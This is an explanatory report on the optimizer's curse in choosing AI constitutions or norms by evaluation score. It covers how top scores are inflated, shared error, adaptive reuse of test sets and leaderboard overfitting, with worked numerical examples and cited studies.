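# The optimizer's curse in choosing a norm for AI systems by its evaluation score

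## What is being chosen, and what its score measures

The optimizer's curse, also called the winner's curse, is the tendency of the best-scoring option to do worse than its score, even when every score is unbiased, meaning right on average. It arises whenever someone measures many options imperfectly and keeps the one that measured best, whether the options are drug compounds, investment funds or job applicants. Some AI developers now choose the written rules for their systems this way. They collect many versions, score each on past situations and keep the top scorer.

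A norm here is a written rule, or set of rules, for how an AI system should behave. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, includes "I should avoid dropping objects from a height" in a long list of rules for robots. For chatbots, *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Choose the response that does not disclose any personal information". A norm made of several rules is a constitution. A constitution can be as short as Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, but one in the DeepMind paper is 306 lines long.

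A developer can put a norm into effect through the prompt or through training. Sermanet and colleagues put the text of the constitution in front of each request and left the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) unchanged. Anthropic, which published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, explains that Claude itself uses the document to generate training material, including sample conversations, responses in line with the constitution and rankings of possible responses. Future versions of Claude can then train on that material. Comparing constitutions takes far less time and computation with prompts, because a developer can swap one prompt for another in seconds, while comparing them by training requires training a separate model for each.

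On either route, the AI's behaviour can depart from the text. Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. A developer evaluating a norm therefore has reason to look at how the AI behaves under it, as well as how well the norm reads.

### Ranking norms by their consequences

To rank norms by their aggregate consequences, a developer runs the AI under each norm on the same situations, scores every outcome and averages the scores. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example of an outcome that could be scored. One section of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public set of rules for its models, tells them to assume good intentions. If a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company, a response that sets out the plan complies with this rule, while one that first demands an ethical justification violates it. A developer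 can mark a few hundred such cases as pass or fail and calculate a pass rate.

The standard for passing has to come from outside the candidate norm, because otherwise each norm would be judged by its own standard. Sermanet and colleagues used people's labels of whether instructions to a robot were undesirable. A constitution's score was the share of cases in which a model applying it agreed with those labels. The best of their generated constitutions scored 84.3%.

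Kumar, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination*, built their standard into a simulation. Six language-model agents on a small grid gather wood, stone and gems for two team projects over 40 turns, and every ten turns the simulation removes the agent that has contributed least. The score for a run is

$$S = \max(0,\ 0.5P + 0.3V - 0.2C),$$

where $P$ is progress on the projects, $V$ the share of agents still alive at the end and $C$ the frequency of aggressive acts. A constitution asking agents to be helpful, harmless and honest averaged 0.249. One that Claude 4.5 Opus wrote for the game averaged 0.332, and the one that an automatic search found averaged 0.556, with "deposit needed resources immediately" as its first rule. The weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 are a value judgment. Kumar and colleagues varied them in 27 combinations, and the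 searched constitution stayed ahead of the helpful-harmless-honest one in all of them, which is reassuring about the weights but leaves open whether these three ingredients are the right ones.

An average score can also hide a decline on one principle or a rare but serious failure. *MedConstBench* (2026), a benchmark of how constitutions steer models in medical ethics, uses a selection rule that guards against the first problem. For each model, the rule considers only constitutions that lower no principle's score by more than 0.1 compared with using no constitution, then picks the one that scores highest on the principle the deployer cares about most. Rare dangers are harder to guard against. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Preferences* that people rating ordinary conversations seldom bring up safety, because dangerous requests are rare and current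 models already refuse many of them. An average over ordinary situations also tends to miss rare dangers, since a norm that fails badly once in ten thousand cases will probably show no such failure in a sample of 400.

### Where the candidates come from

People still write the best-known norms. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes to the Model Spec, and dozens of employees have contributed text. The company revises it repeatedly, most recently in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), which reorganizes the document around five values. Anthropic asked outside experts to comment on its constitution.

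Public consultation produces many more candidates. In an earlier project, Collective Constitutional AI, members of the public proposed guidelines and voted on them, and researchers grouped and rewrote the results as principles. Bell and colleagues automated much of this work. They had a language model split people's free-text wishes for AI into separate principles. One participant's four sentences, for example, became three candidates. Software then grouped similar principles, a model summarized each group, and the procedure kept the highest-scoring summaries.

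Language models can also write rules from scratch. Sermanet and colleagues started with photographs of homes and offices, had one model propose a dangerous addition (a small child, a chainsaw) and another add it to the image, and then asked for a rule to prevent the accident. One resulting rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being." They also had a model invent a case that breaks a rule, amend the rule to cover it, and repeat, with each amended version in effect a new candidate. Amending raised one generated constitution's agreement with human labels from 68.7% to 80.6%.

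Automatic search uses the scores to guide the writing of new candidates. Kumar and colleagues kept three populations of ten constitutions each and, for up to 30 rounds, had a language model mutate mostly the higher-scoring ones. *MAC* (2026) divides the work among four language-model agents, two of which create and edit rules for finding private information in text. It scores the rules by F1, which penalizes both missed phrases and false alarms.

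The supply of candidates is practically unlimited. Even a fixed stock of 58 principles can yield about 30 trillion different constitutions of 15 principles each. The resources needed for scoring limit how many candidates a developer can compare, but norms that go in the prompt take so few that scoring hundreds is routine.

### C3AI: 185 principles and 1,800 conversations

The C3AI study of February 2025 scored a large batch of principles. Kyrychenko and colleagues gathered 495 statements about good behaviour from Anthropic's earlier constitution, public consultation, psychological surveys of human values and other sources. They cut these to 185 and rewrote each as an instruction for choosing between two responses. They then took 1,800 past conversations in which people had picked the better of two responses, and had a small language model, Llama-3-8B, choose between the same responses under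 each principle. A principle's score was the share of conversations in which the model's pick matched the human one, so guessing would give 50%.

The scores averaged 57.8% and ranged from 51.1% to 62.5%. The top three principles, all about caring for people close to the user, scored 62.5%, 62.4% and 62.2%. With a sample of 1,800 conversations, chance typically moves a score near 60% by a little over one percentage point, so a different sample of that size could easily have put those three in a different order.

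Kyrychenko and colleagues mention that a developer could keep the highest-scoring principles before doing any training. They instead cut 185 principles to 14 by keeping those that did not duplicate one another and that fell consistently into the same cluster. This filter doesn't test whether a principle is good, and the 14 include "Risk Embrace" and "Influence Maximization", which few developers would deliberately put in an assistant's rules. They did not train a model on the 14, but they did train one on 15 principles selected by the same method from Anthropic's 58. That model resisted attempts to talk it out of its safeguards better than one trained on all 58 (0.679 against 0.580 on that benchmark) and did slightly worse on a test of misuse.

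The training exercise also shows that two ways of scoring a principle can give very different results. "Medical Advisory Caution" was near the bottom of the 185, with 51.3% agreement. Yet when a judge model applied that principle to compare answers from the model trained on all 58 with the untrained baseline's, it preferred the trained model's answers 62% of the time, one of the best results for any principle. "Human Rights Respect" was among the top principles for conversations about harm, at 61.6% agreement, but a judge applying it preferred the trained model's answers only 34% of the time. These figures measure different things, so they can differ without contradiction. But a developer who intends to train on a norm, and scores it by the cheaper method of having a model pick between ready-made answers, has not measured how the trained system will behave.

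### Selection score, true past value and deployment value

Even when the developer scores the norm exactly as it will operate, three quantities are easy to confuse. Write $s(c,x)$ for the score of the outcome when the AI follows candidate $c$ in situation $x$. The evaluation set is the finite collection of past situations, $x_1$ to $x_n$, on which the developer scores every candidate. A candidate's *selection score* is its average there:

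$$\hat v_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s(c,x_j).$$

The winner is the candidate with the highest selection score. The selection score is the only one of the three quantities that the developer has when choosing.

The *true past value* is the average score the candidate would get on unlimited situations of the same kind as the evaluation set. It is $v_c = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[s(c,x)]$, where $P$ is the process that generated those situations. Nobody can observe it directly. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) treats model evaluation as the textbook problem of estimating a population mean from a limited sample. NIST, the US standards institute, makes a similar distinction in its 2026 publication AI 800-3. According to ExecutiveGov, a news site covering the US government, the publication uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for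 accuracy on the broader population of similar questions.

Two kinds of luck make the selection score differ from the true past value. One is which situations happened to be in the evaluation set. In one part of the DeepMind robot benchmark, only 35 items had human labels, so a single item could change a constitution's score by almost three points. The other is randomness in the AI itself. Kumar and colleagues ran the same helpful-harmless-honest constitution ten times and got scores from 0.15 to 0.35. During their search, they ran each candidate twice.

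The *deployment value* is the average on the situations the AI meets in use. If $Q$ generates those, it is $d_c = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}[s(c,x)]$. Users change, products change, and OpenAI notes that real usage contains a long tail of cases that only show up at scale. For the winner, $w$, the whole gap between the score and what happens in use splits into two parts:

$$\hat v_w - d_w = (\hat v_w - v_w) + (v_w - d_w).$$

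The first bracket is the overstatement, which includes the effect of the optimizer's curse. The second comes from distribution shift, a difference between the situations used for evaluation and those met in use. It can be positive or negative, since real use is sometimes easier than the test. The two brackets need different remedies. Scoring every candidate on ten times as many past situations would shrink the first considerably, but it would not make those situations more like the ones met in use.

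### A hundred candidates and 400 situations

Suppose a developer has 100 candidate norms for an assistant and an evaluation set of 400 past situations. The developer runs the assistant once on every situation under every candidate, 40,000 runs in all, and marks each outcome pass or fail. The candidates' true past values average 80%, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If these values follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie between 78% and 82%, and only two or three exceed 84%.

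The developer sees none of this, only 100 selection scores, each with some luck in it. The standard deviation of a selection score around the candidate's true past value is its measurement error. For a candidate whose true past value is 80%, with situations drawn independently, it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{400}} = 0.02,$$

or 2 points. Such a candidate should pass 320 of the 400 situations on average, but 312 or 328 would surprise nobody. The measurement error here is as large as the spread, so luck contributes as much to the differences among the scores as real differences in quality do.

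With these numbers, the top score is typically about 87%, or 348 passes out of 400. The developer made no marking mistakes, and each of the 100 scores, taken alone, is an unbiased estimate. What pass rate should the developer expect from the winning norm on the next 400 situations of the same kind, and what pass rate in use?

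## Estimating how far the top score is inflated

The developer with 100 candidate norms should expect the winner to pass about 334 of the next 400 situations of the same kind (83.5%), down from about 348 of the 400 in the evaluation set (about 87%). In use, the pass rate could be higher or lower, depending on how the situations there differ from past ones. The drop of 14 passes depends on how many candidates there are, how much they really differ and how noisy their scores are.

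### Three options worth nothing

The term "optimizer's curse" comes from decision analysis, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) imagined a decision maker with three options whose true values are all zero. An analyst estimates each value separately. The estimates are unbiased and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so each is as likely to be too low as too high. The decision maker picks the option with the highest estimate, which averages 0.85 even though the option's true value is zero. The average is above zero because the highest estimate is negative only when all three are, which happens one time in eight.

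The average top estimate is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Others had noticed the effect before Smith and Winkler, who took the idea of "postdecision surprise", the difference between the value a decision maker gets and the value estimated beforehand, from a 1984 paper by Harrison and March.

The result doesn't require a bell curve or equal options. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a proof that takes two inequalities. Let $w$ be the winner and $b$ the candidate with the highest true past value. The winner has the highest score, so $\hat v_w \ge \hat v_b$. Candidate $b$ has the highest true value, so $v_w \le v_b$. Subtracting the second from the first gives

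$$\hat v_w - v_w \;\ge\; \hat v_b - v_b.$$

Nobody knows which candidate is $b$, but luck in the scoring didn't make it the best, so its score is right on average. The right-hand side therefore averages zero, and the left-hand side, which is the overstatement, can't average less than zero. Apart from exact ties, the overstatement averages zero only if the best candidate wins every time. The proof assumes only that each score is unbiased. If the scoring is also too lenient, that error adds to the overstatement.

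The proof gives the direction of the error and leaves its size open. Smith and Winkler explored the size by moving their three options apart, to true values of $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. Their published figures for this case were wrong, because of a mistake in their simulation, and Smith and Winkler's correction (2007) replaced them:

| Separation $\Delta$ | Overstatement as first published | Corrected overstatement | Chance that the best option wins |
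|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The overstatement shrinks as the options move apart, but much more slowly than the original paper's uncorrected figures suggested. With a separation of 1, the best option is chosen almost three times in four, yet the top estimate is still too high by more than half a standard deviation. Ben-Haim's notes, written 12 years after the correction, still reproduce the page with the old figures.

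### A formula for the overstatement

To estimate how much a search over many norms inflates the top score, suppose that the candidates' true past values follow a normal distribution with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$ (the spread). Suppose also that each selection score equals the true past value plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $e$ (the measurement error). Finally, suppose that nobody used earlier scores on the same situations to write the candidates, since such reuse adds further inflation.

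The scores then follow a normal distribution too, and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. Write $\kappa$ for the average of the highest of $K$ draws from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). With $K$ candidates, the top score averages

$$m + \kappa\sqrt{s^2+e^2}.$$

Part of the winner's lead over the mean is quality and the rest is luck. Real differences make up a fraction $s^2/(s^2+e^2)$ of the variance in the scores, and under normal distributions the same fraction of any candidate's lead is real on average. This applies to the winner as well. Once its own score is known, the scores of the losers add no information about its true value. So the winner's true past value averages

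$$m + \kappa\,\frac{s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

and subtracting this from the top score leaves

$$\text{overstatement} = \kappa\,\frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

If $s$ is zero, as in Smith and Winkler's first example, this reduces to $\kappa e$, which is 0.85 for three options with an error of 1.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derived the same formula for language models that rewrite their own instructions. They checked it by splitting a large set of questions in two, picking the best rewrite on one part and measuring it on the other. Across nine settings, the formula's estimate of the fraction of the winner's lead that was real differed from the observed fraction by 0.064 on average. The formula overestimated this fraction where a few rewrites were disastrous, because they increased the spread of scores without adding any good candidates at the top.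 A developer should therefore look at the individual scores before summarizing them by one standard deviation.

The value of $\kappa$ is 1.54 for 10 candidates, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. It has no simple exact formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, a web page that compares ways of computing it, gives an approximation that works in any spreadsheet:

$$\kappa \approx \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{K-0.375}{K+0.25}\right),$$

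where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates the error is below 0.02. Many texts give $\sqrt{2\ln K}$ instead. That is an upper bound, and a loose one: it gives 3.03 for 100 candidates, a fifth too much.

### The hundred norms again

In the running example, the mean is 80%, the spread and the measurement error are both 2 points, and $\kappa$ is 2.51. The top score averages $80 + 2.51\times\sqrt{8} = 87.1\%$. Half the variance in the scores comes from measurement error, so the winner's true past value averages 83.5%, halfway between the mean and the top score. The top score therefore overstates that value by 3.5 points on average.

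This is an average over many searches. In any one search, the overstatement could easily be 2 points or 5, and in about one search in a hundred the winner's true pass rate would be higher than its score. The formula also slightly overestimates the inflation here, because the measurement error of a pass rate falls as the rate rises, from 2.0 points at 80% to 1.8 at 85%. Chance therefore raises the top candidates' scores slightly less than the formula implies.

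The best of the 100 candidates has a true past value of about 85.0%. The developer has usually picked a different one, and the difference of 1.5 points is the regret. It is easy to confuse overstatement and regret, since noise causes both. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, who study experiments such as A/B tests of websites, connect them by an identity. In the notation used here it reads

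$$\underbrace{\hat v_w - v_w}_{\text{overstatement}} = (\hat v_w - v_b) + \underbrace{(v_b - v_w)}_{\text{regret}}.$$

The winner scored 348 passes out of 400 but would average 334, so its score overstates its average by 14 passes. The best candidate would average 340, which is 8 passes below the winner's score and 6 above the winner's average.

The identity probably also explains Smith and Winkler's mistake. Their original simulation seems to have compared the top estimate with the best option's true value instead of the chosen option's. At a separation of 1, the top estimate averages about 1.22, which exceeds the best option's true value by 0.22, the figure they first published. Adding the regret of 0.32 gives the corrected 0.54.

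Regret can be small even when the winner is rarely the best candidate. In the example, the correlation between scores and true past values is 0.71. Simulations in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* show that the top scorer among 100 has an even chance of being truly the best when the correlation is about 0.91. The developer would need about 1,900 situations to reach that correlation, but the average regret would then be less than half a point, so there is little reason to insist on finding the best norm.

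### More candidates, more situations

This table shows how the formula's result changes with the size of the search. The mean is 80% in every row, and the spread is 2 points in every row except the last.

| Candidates | Situations | Top score | Winner's true past value | Best available | Overstatement | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 84.4% | 82.2% | 83.1% | 2.2 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 400 | 87.1% | 83.5% | 85.0% | 3.5 | 1.5 |
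| 1,000 | 400 | 89.2% | 84.6% | 86.5% | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 100 | 1,600 | 85.6% | 84.5% | 85.0% | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| 100, all equal | 400 | 85.0% | 80.0% | 80.0% | 5.0 | 0.0 |

Going from 10 candidates to 1,000 doubles the overstatement, but the developer ends up with a better norm, 84.6% against 82.2%. The curse is therefore a reason to distrust the top score of 89.2%, but not a reason to search less widely, provided that the extra candidates are as good on average as the first ones.

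Testing each candidate on four times as many situations cuts the measurement error in half, from 2 points to 1, and cuts the overstatement by more than two-thirds. The overstatement falls further because chance affects the scores less and real differences account for more of the gaps between candidates. Suppose the developer can do 160,000 runs. Scoring 400 candidates on 400 situations each would produce a winner with a true past value of about 84.2%, and scoring 100 candidates on 1,600 each would produce one at 84.5%. The two winning norms are nearly equally good, but the top score would be 4.2 points too high in the first case and 1.1 in the second, which matters if anyone is going to rely on that score.

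The last row has the largest overstatement but no regret, because every norm on the list would have done equally well. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026), which analyses models scored on a shared validation set, describes the inflation in such a case as "pure selection bias". A developer who saw only the top score, 85.0%, could easily conclude that the winning norm was better than the others. Its score is 5 points above the average, far more than its measurement error of 2, and the lead would be highly significant in a statistical test that treated the winner as the only candidate.

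### When all candidates face the same situations

So far this report has treated each candidate's error as independent of the others'. That would be right if the developer drew a new set of 400 situations for each norm. When all the norms are scored on the same set, they share some of the error. For example, if the set happens to contain many easy requests, every norm scores too high.

An error shared by every option's score doesn't affect which option scores highest. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two options of equal value, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount, say 1. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the top estimate is on average 0.5 too high. If the errors are always the same, both estimates are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the top estimate's average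 error is zero. They also give the example of an oil field, where the estimated value of each way to develop the field depends on the same guess about how much oil is there.

In the formula, this means replacing $e$ by the part of the error that is specific to each candidate. Write the error as $c + \eta_k$, where $c$ is common to all candidates, $\eta_k$ belongs to candidate $k$, and $e_\eta$ is the standard deviation of $\eta_k$. Hu and Tang's version of the result is

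$$\text{overstatement} = \kappa\,\frac{e_\eta^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e_\eta^2}} + \mathbb{E}[c],$$

and the last term is zero for an evaluation set that no earlier search has used. If half the error variance in the running example is shared, then $e_\eta^2$ is 2 where $e^2$ was 4, and the overstatement falls from 3.5 points to about 2.05. The choice improves too. The winner's true past value rises to 84.1%, and regret falls from 1.5 points to 0.9.

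Half is a plausible figure for the share of error variance that two norms have in common. Two norms that each pass 80% of situations, with unrelated results, would disagree on 32% of them. If they disagree on 16%, half the error variance is shared. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models on standard tests and found that the variance of the difference between two models' results was usually close to the variance of one model's results. If the errors were unrelated, it would be twice as large, so about half the error variance is shared. Two norms given to the same model probably have more in common than two different models do, which would make the shared part larger. But norms that lead to almost the same behaviour also have a smaller spread, so the winner is hardly better than the rest.

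A developer who has each candidate's result on every situation can estimate $e_\eta^2$ from the data. For a pair of candidates, the developer takes the difference between their results on each situation, computes the variance of those differences, halves it and divides by the number of situations. The average over many pairs estimates $e_\eta^2$. Subtracting that from the variance of the candidates' scores gives an estimate of $s^2$. Subtracting the full $e^2$ would make the estimated spread too small, because shared luck moves all the scores together and adds nothing to the variance between them. With 16% disagreement and scores whose standard deviation is 2.45 points, the calculation gives $e_\eta^2 = 2$ and $s^2 = 6 - 2 = 4$, as in the example.

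Shared luck still affects the score itself. In the example, the error it causes has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, so the developer could subtract the expected overstatement from the top score and still be off by that much in either direction because the set as a whole was easy or hard.

#### Repeated runs

Luck in the choice of situations (which Wang calls data noise) and luck from the AI's own randomness (prediction noise) require different remedies. Comparing models on the same questions removes much of the data noise, because similar models tend to do badly on the same questions. Prediction noise remains, and in Wang's comparisons it was usually larger than data noise. Averaging several answers to each question reduces it.

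Pairing and averaging results can make much smaller differences between models detectable. HumanEval has 164 programming problems. If two models each solve about half of them, their scores must differ by about 11 percentage points to separate them in an analysis that ignores that both were tested on the same problems. Pairing the results problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and averaging as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

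Repeated runs are useful to a developer who has run out of past situations. If all of the candidate-specific error in the running example came from the AI's own randomness, running each norm four times on the same 400 situations would cut $e_\eta^2$ from 2 to 0.5 and the overstatement from about 2.05 points to 0.6. Adding 1,200 new situations would reduce both by the same amount, but it would also halve the common error, which repetition leaves at 1.4 points. Repetition also can't correct the error that arises when the set happens to contain many of the situations that a norm suits best.

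### Does the curse spoil the choice?

One could object that none of this should change which norm the developer adopts, because the top scorer is still the best bet even though it may be worse than its score. The statistician Andrew Gelman takes this view in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (Gelman, 2026), where he explains that the curse makes a naive estimate of the result too optimistic but does not mean that the optimizer is making bad decisions.

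When all scores are equally noisy, the objection is right. Under the assumptions above, a higher score always means a higher expected true past value, so no other choice based on the same scores would do better on average. Lowering every candidate's lead by the same fraction leaves the order unchanged. The regret then comes from noise in the data, and the developer would face it under any rule. Berman and colleagues found this in simulations, and they recommend uncorrected averages for minimizing regret whenever the treatments differ at all. Some corrections set aside part of the data to get an unbiased estimate, which leaves less for finding the winner. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* (2022) adds that picking the best units is easier than measuring how good they are.

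But the objection fails when some scores are noisier than others. The most common case is a comparison with the norm already in use. Suppose the current norm passes 85%, measured on tens of thousands of past situations, and the developer runs the search over 100 candidates with independent errors. The winner scores 87.1%, but its expected true past value is 83.5%. A developer who switched because of the higher score would lower the pass rate by 1.5 points on average.

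Selection can inflate a score even when there is only one candidate. Hu and Tang consider a proposed change that is truly worse than the status quo by one measurement error, say 2 points, and that the developer adopts only if it measures better. This will happen by chance about 16% of the time. The measured gain is right on average over all tests, but the gain measured when the developer adopts the change is too high by an average of 1.53 measurement errors, about 3 points.

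Unequal noise within a group of candidates can also lead to a worse choice. Suppose that 90 of the 100 norms are scored on 1,600 situations each and the other ten on only 100, giving measurement errors of 1 point and 4 points respectively. All 100 come from the same population as before, with a mean of 80% and a spread of 2 points, and their errors are independent. The ten are no better than the rest, but their scores vary twice as much, and one of them wins about two-thirds of the time. When that happens, the winning score averages 88%, while the norm's true past value averages 81.6%. Across all searches, the top scorer's true past value averages about 82.6%. Excluding the ten and choosing the top scorer among the other 90 raises that average to 84.4%.

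Mahdian, Mao and Wang (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Noisy Observations*, proved that picking the highest observed value can have a regret arbitrarily many times larger than the best possible rule's, even with two options and unbiased errors. This is a worst-case result, in which the true values are whatever makes the rule look worst, so it doesn't predict the regret in an ordinary search. They also found a rule that keeps the regret within a constant factor of the best possible. As *Reward Selection with Noisy Observations* (2023) describes, it subtracts from each score a penalty that depends on the score's noise, then picks the highest result.

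A developer with an idea of how true values are distributed can use a more direct rule. *Empirical Bayes Selection for Value Maximization* recommends choosing the candidates with the highest expected true value given their scores. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which pulls each estimate toward a prior estimate, leads to the same choice. In the example above, a late arrival tested on 100 situations would need an impossible score of about 102% to match a well-measured norm that scored 85.5%.

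Inflation is harder to estimate when nobody knows which scores are noisy. Denrell and Liu (2012), in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*, showed that the highest performers may then have lower expected ability than those somewhat below them. This happens in the mixture of 90 and ten norms if we don't know how many situations each norm was scored on. A norm that scored 85% is probably one of the 90, and its expected true past value is 83.2%. A norm that scored 90% is almost certainly one of the ten, and its expected true past value is only 82.1%.

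Scoring every candidate the same number of times on the same situations removes most of this problem, but some norms may still have noisier scores than others. A vague rule, for instance, might lead an AI to behave differently from one run to the next when a precise rule would not. Kumar and colleagues ran a single constitution ten times, and their results show how large that variation can be. With only one or two runs per candidate, a developer can hardly tell an erratic norm from a good one that got the same score.

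## Allowing for repeated use of the same evaluation set

The formula for the overstatement assumes that the developer wrote every candidate before seeing any scores. But a developer usually scores some norms, rewrites the better ones and scores the new versions on the same situations. This practice, called adaptive reuse, can inflate the top score far more than one would expect from the number of candidates.

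### Why counting candidates is not enough

Suppose the developer whose best norm out of 100 scored 87.1%, with an expected true past value of 83.5%, writes ten small edits of that norm. Each edit changes the outcome in about 4% of situations, in the long run as often for the better as for the worse, so none is a real improvement. The edited norms keep nearly all of the original's results, including the lucky ones, and the best of the ten gets some further luck and scores about 88%. Two more such rounds raise the score to about 89.5%. The true past value is still 83.5%, so the overstatement has grown from about 3.5 points to about 6. The developer has scored 130 norms by then, and for 130 independent candidates the formula gives an overstatement of only 3.7 points.

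Merging norms can inflate the score more, even with fewer candidates. Suppose a developer has two constitutions, each with one rule for each of 20 topics, and an evaluation set with 20 situations per topic. Both constitutions would pass 80% of situations on every topic in the long run. For each topic, the developer keeps the rule from whichever constitution passed more of the 20 situations. The better score averages 17, one more than the long-run average of 16. If each rule affects only its own topic and the AI would respond the same way in a second run, the merged constitution passes an average of 340 of the 400 situations, or 85%, but would pass only 80% of new situations.

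The overstatement for the merged constitution is 5 points, because choosing rule by rule amounts to picking from $2^{20}$ combinations, more than a million, even though the developer scored only two constitutions. The formula gives 1.1 points for the better of two whole constitutions and zero for a single candidate, so the developer would miss the overstatement by treating the merged constitution as the only finalist, as it might. With ten equally good constitutions to take rules from, the merged one would score about 93%, while the best of the ten as written would score about 83%.

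These figures apply when the constitutions' results are unrelated. If two of them disagreed on 16% of situations instead of 32%, merging them would inflate the score by 3.5 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) calls it "adaptive benchmarking" when the test items influence which version of a system the developer reports, as they do here.

### A majority vote of random answers

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how misleading scores can become when the same evaluation set is used repeatedly, through a construction that requires no knowledge of the subject being tested. It studies competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants submit answers to a test and see their scores on a public leaderboard. Suppose the test has 400 yes/no items, and an entrant submits 100 lists of answers produced by tossing a coin.

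A random list gets 200 items right on average, with a standard deviation of 10. The best of the 100 gets about 225, or 56%, because of the ordinary optimizer's curse. The entrant then reverses every answer in each list that scored below half, which turns a score of 190 into 210 and raises the average to 208, or 52%. For any one item, about 52 of the 100 lists are now right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. The entrant submits the majority answer for each item. That answer is right about 65% of the time, so the final list gets about 262 items right, but it would do no better than chance on new items.

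Each score gives away a very small amount of information about the hidden answers, and the vote adds these amounts together. With $k$ lists and $n$ items, the vote's expected score is roughly

$$\frac12 + \frac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}},$$

as long as $k$ is well below $n$. The best single list improves much more slowly. On 400 items the comparison looks like this:

| Random lists | Best single list | Majority vote |
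|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 55% |
| 100 | 56% | 65% |
| 400 | 57% | 79% |
| 1,000 | 58% | 90% |

The published version is a little weaker because Blum and Hardt drop the lists that score below half instead of reversing them. With 100 lists, that gives about 61%. They tried it on 12,000 random labels, 4,000 of which determined the leaderboard score. The final list scored much better than chance on those 4,000 but only at chance on the other 8,000.

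A developer who reads the results, merges the clauses of norms that happened to score well, and drops the rest is following much the same steps as the entrant with the coin, even without bad intentions. Each draft's score contains some luck, and the selected drafts have more than their share of it. An AI that weighs many of their clauses against one another behaves a bit like a vote.

A search over norms should normally do less damage than the vote, for two reasons. First, reversing a wrong answer to a yes/no item gives the right one, but the opposite of a bad response to a user is often another bad response. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), a study of AI agents that do machine learning research, mentions earlier work showing that tests with many possible answers are harder to exploit for this reason. This protection is weaker for a norm that decides only whether to comply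 or refuse, which comes fairly close to a yes/no test. Second, a clause is a general instruction, so it can't easily pass one situation and fail another that is nearly the same, whereas a coin can.

### How the error grows with the number of uses

Theory gives very different guarantees for the two cases. If the developer fixes all $k$ candidates in advance, a standard result (Hoeffding's inequality, applied to each candidate in turn) bounds the chance that any score is off by more than $\varepsilon$:

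$$\Pr(\text{some error} > \varepsilon) \le 2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

The error therefore grows at most like $\sqrt{\log k/n}$. For 100 candidates and 400 situations, all the scores are within 10.2 points of the true past values with at least 95% probability. For 10,000 candidates and the same 400 situations, this margin increases by 2.5 points, to 12.7.

The guarantee is much weaker when earlier scores shape later candidates. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains that a simple adaptive strategy can produce an error of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, and that no strategy can produce a larger one, apart from logarithmic factors, when the test reports exact scores. A test needs about 26,000 items to keep the score of the best of 1,000 random lists within 1 point of its true value on average, and about a million to do the same for the majority vote.

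A useful bound is possible even for an adaptive search, using a method that suits norms because they are texts. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* describes a 2021 proposal by Arora and Zhang to measure how much information someone would need to describe the final result to a referee who knows the field but has learned nothing from the test. If $b$ bits are enough, the result is one of at most $2^b$ possibilities that the referee could have listed in advance, so the bound for fixed candidates applies with $k=2^b$.

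The merged constitution above takes 20 bits to specify, one for each choice of rule. With 400 situations, that guarantees an error below about 15 points, which is too loose to help much when the actual inflation is 5 points. A constitution that takes 1,000 bits (about 1,000 characters of English after very good compression) would need about 35,000 situations to guarantee an error below 10 points. Short norms that an informed outsider might have suggested anyway are the safest, and long lists of exceptions, each added after a failure on the evaluation set, are the least safe.

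### Image tests and Kaggle competitions

In practice, heavy reuse has often done much less harm than the worst case. The best-known evidence comes from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled pictures that researchers had used to compare their models for almost a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets by repeating the original procedures as closely as they could, with 2,000 new pictures for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Every model was less accurate on the new pictures, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

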